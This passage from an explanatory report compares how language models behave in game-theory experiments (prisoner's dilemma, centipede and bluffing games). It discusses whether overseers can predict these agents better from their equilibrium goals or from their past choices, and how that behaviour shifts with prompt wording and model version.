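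The same model can behave very differently in two studies. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every one-shot game and throughout all its ten-round games. In Affonso's experiments, it cooperated only 20% of the time, and more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). The two studies used different games and opponents, and Affonso let the models choose more randomly. Pal and colleagues also always called cooperation L and listed it first, whereas Affonso varied the letters and their order. Some of Llama's cooperation in Pal and colleagues' games may therefore have been a preference for the first option.

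### Are the departures systematic?

An overseer can still predict an agent that departs from backward induction if it departs in a regular way, and many of the models are very regular. Gemini 3 Pro didn't cooperate in the last round of any of its 61 games, even though Affonso had set the models to answer with considerable randomness. Saponara and colleagues found their models much more uniform than people, whose choices vary widely. In the version of the centipede game that ends with nothing, a player who tosses a coin at every node matches the human data more closely than six of the eight models do, even after the researchers told the models what kind of person to imitate. Pal and colleagues often got 50 identical answers, but this is weaker evidence of regularity because they had chosen settings that make a model repeat itself.

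But regular behaviour doesn't have to follow from the agent's goals. Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied this with a bluffing game in which each player secretly draws a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other's claim. A player gains 3 points for making a higher claim than the opponent, gains 4 for catching a bluff, and loses 2 for a false accusation. Challenging breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff, since 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0. In the equilibrium they calculated, players bluff whenever they draw a 1 or 2 and are otherwise honest.

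The models' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. None of the models the researchers could test followed the equilibrium's rule about when to bluff. A single bluffing rate, fitted to each model's past choices, predicted its other choices at least as well as any equilibrium they tried, including versions that allow for random errors. In this game, an overseer would have done better to rely on the agent's past choices than on its goals.

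The record can also mislead if the circumstances change. When the researchers described the bluffing game differently, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. An overseer who uses such a rate should measure it under several descriptions of the same game.

It isn't clear whether stronger models make more systematic errors. In Teo's experiments, the largest Qwen model gave almost the same number in the two-thirds game at every level of randomness, but in the public goods game larger models varied slightly more in their first contributions. Both results come from small models, and neither distinguishes errors from unusual goals.

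Behaviour also changes between versions. GPT-5.1 mostly passed from the third node of the centipede game on, but GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took the money at those nodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no drop. The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, so someone overseeing a later model can't assume it will treat the last round as its predecessor did.
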